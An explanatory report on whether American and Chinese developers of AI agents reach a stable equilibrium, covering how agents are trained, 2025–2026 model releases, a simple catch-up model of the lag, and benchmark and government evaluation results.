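# Whether the United States and China reach a stable equilibrium in advanced AI agents

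## What are American and Chinese developers competing over?

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They now compete hardest over AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or other software. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet and correct a mistake that a chatbot would only explain how to fix. American developers lead, and Chinese developers have followed some months behind.

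The companies are competing for paid work. OpenAI's September 2026 pitch to business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes an agent that writes code, looks for discrepancies in financial statements and operates the same applications that office staff use. The two governments are also concerned with security, because an agent that can repair software can often break into it. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in the company's "critical" category for cybersecurity, which means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Shortly before an expected meeting of the two presidents, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as still racing while voicing their own worries about the risks.

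### What an agent does

Suppose a programmer at an online shop types, "The checkout charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. Find the cause and fix it."

The model can only produce text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness, lists the tools the model may use and carries out the commands it writes. The model first writes a command to search the shop's code for the word "discount". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. This cycle repeats throughout the task. The agent opens two files that look relevant and finds the shop's rule that a second discount applies to the already reduced price. It writes a small test to check that a $100 order with a 10 percent code and a 20 percent code costs $72. The checkout returns $70 because the code adds the two percentages together.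 The agent rewrites that line, runs the test again, and gets $72. Then it runs the rest of the shop's tests to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. One fails because the page that prints receipts still adds the percentages. The agent fixes that too, runs all the tests again, and reports its changes for the programmer to review.

The same loop can run for hours. On its Kimi blog, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described an internal test in which its model Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking on top of an open-source body model with 402 muscle components. The work took 167 missions and 420 reviews. At first the simulated figure collapsed within seconds, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds with alternating strides. When one way of improving the arm movements failed, the agent ran experiments on the simulator to find out why.

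Most uses are more modest. The programmer Simon Willison wanted a video comparing two animations, one above the other, and OpenAI's agent made it from a few sentences about labels and dimensions (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). He also reports a complaint from another early user, Theo Browne, who had asked the same model for a new level of the video game Outer Wilds. After two hours, the agent stopped to ask which of two cryptic file names one of its own helper programs should use, and Browne had no way to answer. Agents can also do damage, such as by deleting data, so developers sell controls along with them. OpenAI lets an organisation restrict its agent to approved websites and require a person's approval before a consequential action.

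### How developers train one

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts with an enormous set of random numbers called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion of them (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The training software takes a passage of text, hides what comes next, and has the model predict it one token at a time (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). It then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal about language, code and the world, but it is poor at carrying out tasks because it has been trained only to continue documents and has not yet been rewarded for completing a job.

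That reward comes in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. The model tries the same task many times in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. Coding suits this method because attempts can be scored by running tests. In the discount example, an attempt that ends with every test passing might score 1 and any other attempt 0. The method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model compares each attempt's score with the average across attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The software rescales those differences, then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed ones less so. After a very large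 number of tasks, the model can pick up habits such as writing a test before changing the code, because attempts that include them tend to pass.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows fairly clearly what the second stage adds, because Moonshot did not pretrain a new model for it but gave Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. The score on Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, Moonshot's own benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for long coding jobs, rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. American developers also rely on both stages. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend), in a statement that appears in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which is training one model on the outputs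 of a stronger one. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of using it on a huge scale.

### What computing power is for

Both stages run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. OpenAI told Axios that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. A developer with more chips can train a larger model, train it on more text, or give it more attempts at more tasks. It can also run more experiments that might fail.

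Developers need computing power both to train models and to run them for customers. As a rule of thumb, training on one token takes about six calculations for every parameter in use, and producing one token for a customer takes about two. Agents produce a lot of tokens, since they write commands, go over the results and often reason at length before each step. Willison, who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, records that the drawing cost him 11.55 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at "max". Nearly all of the extra money went on computation. A company short of chips therefore has to ration computation both when it trains a model and when customers use it, which is why American limits on chip exports to China matter at both stages.

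### Open and closed models

A closed model stays on computers its developer controls or rents, and customers send it text and pay by the token. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are mostly open-weight, but OpenAI has published an open-weight family called gpt-oss, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed.

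A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who gets which abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that use the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass a check. A developer can't control access this way once the model is on other people's machines. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (July 2026) that whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They can also adapt the model to their own purposes, which is much of the appeal of having the weights.

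"Free to download" can mislead, though. Willison had a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion parameters running on a laptop in November 2026. Kimi K3 is about a hundred times that size and, as McGuire points out, needs specialised chips in a data centre, almost all of them from American firms. Most users of the big Chinese models therefore pay someone to run them, often the developer. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for K3.1 Pro, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. (Models differ in how many tokens they spend on a job, so a quarter of the price per token is not always a quarter of the bill.)

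With open-weight models, American and Chinese developers also compete over whose models everyone else builds on. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models too early. They argued that restrictions would drive innovation abroad and leave the field to China. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had never advocated a ban.

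### The developers

On the American side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Its current models are Astra, the most capable, and Sol, which is cheaper and meant for everyday work. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google makes Gemini and, unlike the other two, has long designed its own AI chips.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes Kimi, is currently the strongest of the Chinese developers. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Z.AI, still often called by its older name, Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, is by far the largest company of the four. Its Qwen models come in many sizes, some small enough to fit on a phone.

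### Releases since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and coding. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. But R1 was a weak agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that it solved 25.4 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software that a model has to repair.

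Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, solved 56.2 percent of the same set. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but it trailed older American models at this kind of work. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 63.0 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7 percent.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is larger than any recent flagship from DeepSeek or Zhipu, on 16 July and posted its weights on 27 July. Shen reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

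OpenAI, Google and Moonshot released competing models within two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, after its own staff had been using it for weeks. On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Subscribers got it on 13 October (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison noted that no open-weight model had scored so highly relative to the frontier, meaning the best public models at the time. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them available on the model-sharing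 site Hugging Face on 5 November.

Anthropic responded on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Government directives had earlier forced it to pull models from both lines (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on 17 November and priced the new Astra 20 percent below the old one.

In early December 2026, the strongest publicly available agent is Claude Fable 5.2, followed closely by GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are American and closed. The strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight. It trails them by a few months and costs a quarter as much per token.

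## What would count as a stable equilibrium?

People use "stable equilibrium" to mean that Chinese models keep trailing American ones by a few months, that the two governments stop changing their policies, that customers divide into two camps, or that Washington and Beijing sign an agreement. Evidence for one of these may have no bearing on the others.

The lag between American and Chinese models is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The lag is steady if it stays within a band, say five to nine months, and returns there after a disturbance.

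Government policies are in a strategic equilibrium, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, when neither side would gain by changing its own policy while the other side's stays the same. Suppose the United States restricts chip exports as tightly as it can and China subsidises its own chipmakers as heavily as it can. Those policies are in equilibrium if each government would do worse by easing off alone, even if both would prefer that they both ease off.

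The market might divide, with American developers keeping the buyers who will pay for the best agent and Chinese developers keeping those who want a low price or want to run the model on their own machines. This division would last only if most customers stayed with the same group of developers and both groups earned enough to pay for their next models.

A negotiated settlement is an agreement between the governments. They might limit the largest training runs, for example, and let inspectors check.

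Any of these can exist without the rest. The lag could stay near seven months for years because Chinese developers copy at a constant speed, while both governments keep changing their export rules and subsidies. Both governments could race all-out, with neither able to gain by stopping alone, while the lag grows every year. The market could stay divided even if Chinese models caught up, since a bank that has built an American agent into its systems has reasons not to switch.

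A settlement can also be in force even though one side would gain by leaving it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships at a ratio of 5:5:3. The ratio held for more than a decade. Then the Japanese government decided it would do better without the limit, gave notice in 1934, and was free of it at the end of 1936.

### A simple model of catching up

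Economists have modeled leaders and followers for sixty years. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) started from the observation that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new techniques earlier. The simpler of their two models assumes that everyday practice runs a fixed number of years behind the best available knowledge, and that education shortens the delay. Nelson and Phelps weren't satisfied with this model, partly because the delay doesn't depend on how much people would gain from the techniques they haven't adopted yet.

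In their other model, practice improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best available knowledge. Someone far behind improves quickly because there is a lot to adopt. As the distance shrinks, improvement slows until practice improves only as fast as knowledge does, and the distance then stops changing. The steady lag is a result of this model, so one can ask what would make it longer or shorter.

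*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) gives one reason a follower would gain more from the leader when it is further behind. Copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, but it tends to get more expensive as the follower catches up, which slows the follower down. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) uses a version in which the follower also makes its own discoveries. These ideas are enough for a rough model of the AI competition.

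The unit of measurement here is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Let G be the gap in points between the best American and the best Chinese model. The American frontier gains g points a year. The best Chinese score gains h points a year from Chinese developers' own work. It also gains k times G from spillovers, meaning everything that comes more easily because someone else got there first. Spillovers include published papers, engineers who change employers, distillation, and the bare knowledge that a method works. The gap grows by whatever the leader gains and shrinks by whatever the follower gains, so its rate of change is

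dG/dt = g − h − kG

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero:

steady gap = (g − h) / k

The frontier climbs g points a year, so dividing the gap by g turns it into a lag in years:

steady lag = (g − h) / (k × g)

With g = 14, h = 6 and k = 1, the lag is close to seven months, which is the average Epoch AI measured between 2023 and the end of 2025. The value of g is realistic. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had advanced 15.5 points a year since April 2024, with a 90 percent range of 13 to 18. The values of h and k are illustrative, not estimates.

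With these numbers, the gap holds steady at 8 points, where both sides gain 14 points a year. The steady lag is 8/14 of a year, or about 7 months. If the gap were only 3 points, Chinese developers would gain 6 points a year from their own work and 3 from spillovers, for a total of 9 against the Americans' 14, so the gap would widen. If it were 12 points, they would gain 18 a year and the gap would narrow.

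| Case | g | h | k | Steady gap (points) | Steady lag (months) | Time for half of a disturbance to fade (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Chinese developers' own progress halves | 14 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| Spillovers halve | 14 | 6 | 0.5 | 16 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| Frontier speeds up by half | 21 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Frontier and own progress both speed up by half | 21 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

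Halving k always doubles the steady lag. The effect of halving h depends on its initial size, which can't be inferred from a seven-month lag alone. The gap is also 8 points when h = 10 and k = 0.5, and when h = 0 and k = 1.75. Halving Chinese developers' own progress would stretch the lag to more than 15 months in the first case but have no effect in the second, where they make no progress of their own. So people can agree on the length of the lag and still disagree about what an American restriction would achieve. Very roughly, a shortage of chips lowers h and a crackdown on distillation lowers k, though copying takes chips too.

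### Why a flat line is not enough

If the lag stayed at seven months for two years, the graph would look the same under two different explanations. Spillovers could be holding the gap at 8 points, as in the table's starting point. Or k could be zero, and Chinese developers could happen to be gaining 14 points a year entirely by their own efforts.

Now suppose that a chip shortage lowers Chinese scores by 4 points. The gap grows to 12 points and the lag to about 10 months. With spillovers, Chinese scores now rise by 18 points a year, because there is more to copy. The extra gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is the time in years, so with k = 1 half of it disappears in about eight months and almost two thirds in a year. Without spillovers (k = 0), the gap stays at 12 points until another disturbance changes it. Only the case with spillovers is stable, but the two cases look the same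 until a disturbance occurs.

The speed of recovery also helps to estimate k, which the lag alone can't do. After three years, 5 percent of a disturbance remains if k = 1, and 22 percent if k = 0.5. If k is small, the years from 2027 to 2030 may be too short to see the lag return to its old level. If new disturbances arrive every few months, as they did in the autumn of 2026, the lag may never get close to its steady value, even though the pull towards it is real.

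Measurement error also limits how narrow the band can be. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 145, with a confidence interval from 142.8 to 147.0. At 14 points a year, that interval spans more than three months of frontier progress. A change in the lag from seven months to six therefore means very little, and a band of five to nine months is about as narrow as the data could support.

### When the frontier speeds up

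A steady lag can go with a growing gap. Epoch AI fitted the frontier from December 2021 to December 2025 with two straight lines and found that the pace changed in April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. At the old pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of 4.9 points. At the new pace it is 9.0 points. Someone who plotted only the gap would conclude that China was falling behind, while someone who plotted only the lag would see no change. (The date of the turn is uncertain by many months, and Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit better than two lines.)

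If g rises, the lag stays the same only if h rises in the same proportion, as in the last row of the table. That could happen if developers in both countries adopt the same new method. The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which Chinese developers also adopted. If h doesn't change, the lag lengthens, but the formula can be rewritten as (1 − h/g)/k, which can't exceed 1/k as long as h isn't negative. With k = 1, the lag can't exceed a year, however fast the Americans advance.

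During the change, the gap in points and the lag in months can move in opposite directions. Suppose that g jumps from 14 to 21 and h from 6 to 9 on the same day. Chinese models then climb at 17 points a year through scores that the frontier had passed at 14 a year. After about five months, the gap has widened from 8 points to 9.4, but the lag has fallen from 6.9 months to 5.4. Someone looking only at the lag over those months would conclude that China was catching up, while someone looking only at the gap would conclude that it was falling behind. The lag then drifts back up to 6.9 months.

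The lag has the technical advantage of not depending on how the ECI scale is spaced. ECI is an index, and nobody can say that the step from 130 to 140 is the same size as the step from 140 to 150. Stretching part of the scale would change the gap in points, but not the date on which the frontier first reached a given score. A defence ministry, though, may care more about what the best American agent can do that the best Chinese one can't, and a seven-month lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is fast.

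### Convergence, divergence and overtaking

The main alternatives to a steady lag are that it disappears, that it grows without limit, or that the lead changes hands.

Convergence means that the lag shrinks to roughly zero and stays there. In the equation, this requires h to rise to g or k to become very large. With k = 8, for example, the steady gap is a single point, which Epoch AI's method treats as a tie. Economists often use "convergence" more loosely, for a follower that grows as fast as the leader while remaining behind. A steady lag counts as convergence in that sense, so quotations from the growth literature can mislead.

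Divergence means that the lag keeps growing. If k fell to zero and h stayed at 6, the gap would widen by 8 points a year and the lag by almost seven months a year. A lag that is rising to a longer steady value can look the same at first. If k halved, the lag would go from 6.9 months to 9.6 after one year, 11.2 after two and 12.2 after three, approaching 13.7. The increases shrink each year, which distinguishes this case from divergence, but it takes a couple of years to see that.

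In the equation above, a follower that still learns from the leader can't fall behind for good, because spillovers grow in proportion to the gap without limit. Benhabib and Spiegel compared this with a model in which distant technologies are harder to adopt, so the help a follower gets from the leader has a ceiling. If the follower's own progress plus that ceiling is less than the leader's progress, it keeps falling further behind. They tested both models on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the results favoured a ceiling. By their estimate, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that line, 22 grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. As Benhabib and Spiegel acknowledge, they estimated the line from the same data, so this isn't a successful forecast.

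National economies are a distant comparison for AI laboratories, but a ceiling on spillovers is easy to imagine in AI, since a developer may know exactly how a rival trained its agent and lack the chips to do the same. Suppose spillovers can never add more than 10 points a year. With g = 14 and h = 6, the ceiling has no effect, because Chinese developers need only 8 points from spillovers to keep pace. If the frontier speeds up to 17 points a year and h stays at 6, they can gain at most 16 and fall another point behind each year. A lag that has been stable for years could therefore start to grow even if no one tightens any restrictions.

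Repeated overtaking means the lead passes back and forth. *Leapfrogging* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1991) traces such reversals to occasional major changes in technology. The leading country has so much experience with the old methods that the new ones don't look like an improvement. A lagging country has less experience and lower wages, so it uses the new methods to break into the market. If they turn out to be more productive, it takes the lead. This seems less likely in AI than in an industry like textiles, because the leading developers release new models every few months and can try a rival's idea in the next one. A reversal would take a new method that made the Americans' existing chips or training systems much less useful.

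One country can overtake another without a technological upheaval. In the two-country model of *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015), each country builds up knowledge from its own discoveries and from the other's. If knowledge crosses the border efficiently enough, the two countries can keep overtaking each other indefinitely. Economists call this path an equilibrium, even though it isn't settled in the ordinary sense.

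### What the equation leaves out

It treats g, h and k as separate constants, but they affect one another and change over time. Chinese developers use the same engineers and chips for copying and for original work. In the simplest version of Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a follower should put everything into imitation while it is far behind and switch to innovation once it gets close. On that view, h would rise and k would fall as the lag shortened. Copying can also slow the leader. Barro and Sala-i-Martin found that when intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. If cheap imitations cut into American developers' revenue, a high k would eventually reduce g.

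The equation includes spillovers in only one direction, but American developers can also read Chinese papers and download Chinese weights. It also treats progress as smooth, but real models arrive in jumps. Between Chinese releases the lag grows by a day every day, so a fair comparison has to cover several releases on each side. Finally, the equation describes only public models. If American companies began waiting longer to release their best agents, the measured lag would shrink even though Chinese developers had not caught up at all.

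The most serious omission may be automated research. If agents speed up research at the company that owns them, g depends on how good the leader's agents already are, and the competition may have no fixed gap to return to.

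## How far behind are Chinese agents, and has the lag been steady?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Evaluators disagree about whether the lag is growing. The tests most similar to agents' real work tend to show the longest lags.

### Epoch AI's record since 2023

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

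The index accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, explains that Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 percent on each benchmark and how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI then uses a statistical fit to find the capability score that best predicts all of a model's results. A model can be scored without results on every benchmark, which helps because few evaluators run every Chinese model on every benchmark.

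The table gives the release-day lag for each Chinese model that set a new Chinese high, based on the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model to reach that score | Lag on release day (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 |
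| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.1 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |

The Chinese scores rise fairly smoothly, but the lag varies from three to eight months, partly because the top American score rises in steps. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, so its lag is five months counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counted from GPT-5. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 151.6 in late September, which makes the lag almost seven months.

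The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the model scores below GPT-5, and at the high end it would have beaten every American model in the table on the day it came out. This range probably overstates the uncertainty about the lag. Nearly every model's interval extends much further above its score than below it, which suggests uncertainty about the scale itself, and that would move American and Chinese scores together.

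Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country. In October 2025, it put the best open models three months and about 7 points behind. In May 2026, it reported that the gap had averaged four months and 8 points since January. At the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the frontier, 8 points would be about six months of progress. Much of the difference between four months and six is probably due to frontier scores rising in steps. The first American model to pass a given score usually lands well above it, and counting from that model's release date makes the lag shorter.

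### Tests by the American and British governments

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It borrowed its method from the people who design exams. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals δ, the model has an even chance. CAISI ran the models on the tasks and looked for the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

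CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so if GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, V4 Pro would solve it about one time in fifteen.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own technical report, V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 came closest to GPT-5, from August 2025. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't choose them based on V4's results. It could still have favoured certain kinds of test from the start, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that a US government body probably has a political agenda.

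According to the same article, CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had stayed roughly constant. But in its text, CAISI puts the American lead at roughly eight months and doesn't say that the lead is growing.

CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it resembled the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities and the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. This does not establish that China gained two months on the United States between April and June, because the July results include no test of abstract reasoning, a domain in which V4 had scored 46 percent against 79 for GPT-5.5. Dropping a weak domain would shorten the measured lag even if nothing else changed.

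The British measurements cover only cybersecurity. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones needing more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

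GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier of February 2026, but UK AISI warned that this does not show how quickly an open model will match the jumps made in April. That month, two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI's testing began.

By October the estimate was near the top of the British range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its dated findings, puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of ECI made only from cybersecurity tests. In September, Epoch AI reported that open models were also about seven months behind on a test of how well they reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture. These results all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

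### Do agents lag more than exam scores suggest?

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 vary enormously by subject. These are percentages from the same set of tests:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science at graduate level | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
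| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Difficult cybersecurity puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

On the two exams, the models score nearly the same. On tasks that require using tools over many steps, GLM-5.2 falls behind, and on PortBench it gets little more than half of GPT-5.5's score. CAISI had found the same pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. Kimi scored 89.3 percent to GPT-5's 89.8 on a broad knowledge test, but 40.0 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 on a set of cybersecurity challenges.

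Part of the contrast exists because the exams are too easy. When the best models all score between 97 and 100 percent in mathematics, the test can't show how much better one of them is. Chinese models may therefore also lag in mathematics on harder problems. According to scaling01, Kimi K3's early results on FrontierMath, a much harder set, were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

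UK AISI and the US government's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32.2 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, as The Decoder reported. K3 never reached the most serious outcome the benchmark measures, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

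The other part of the evaluation was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, while the most capable public American models had done so in six or seven of ten.

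K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks, so refusals don't explain the low scores. But UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability depends on one benchmark. The network also had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Converting the difference between 32 and 76 percent into months would require knowing when American models scored 32. The difference does show that a model close to the frontier on general rankings can be far from it on a demanding agent task.

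The lag seems to be greater on long tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was released. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

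The natural measure of the lag would be the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 had about the autonomous ability of frontier models from late 2024. It later estimated a time horizon of just under an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, roughly matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. If horizons double about every four months, as scaling01 estimates for software tasks, an agent eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as a frontier agent can.

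METR then revised its test, and the revised series included no Chinese models when the forum writer louismegatron examined it in the spring of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation has limited capacity and may skip some releases. The best-known measure of agents therefore provides no recent estimate of China's lag.

Louismegatron used the older data to argue that the lag matters less than it seems. If a model solves a task with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A cheap Chinese model that succeeds half the time would therefore succeed at least once in two attempts 75 percent of the time, and two attempts could still cost less than one by an American model. But attempts at the same task aren't really independent, because a model that doesn't know how to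 do something will usually fail again. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy for code that has tests but hard for a market analysis.

Chinese models do not trail on every agent test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks in a command-line terminal, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). In June, GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report on research by Bloomberg Intelligence. The same model scored 41.7 percent on PortBench, which is private, and that seems to make a large difference to the results.

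### Tuning to public tests

A developer can download a public benchmark, train on similar problems, and keep adjusting the model until the score goes up. The questions may also get into the training data by accident. Keeping the questions secret prevents both problems, or at least reduces them.

An analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks, made soon after DeepSeek V4 came out, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It counted the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each score threshold, usually set at every five percentage points. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 crossings, the analysis estimated a current lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.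 On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

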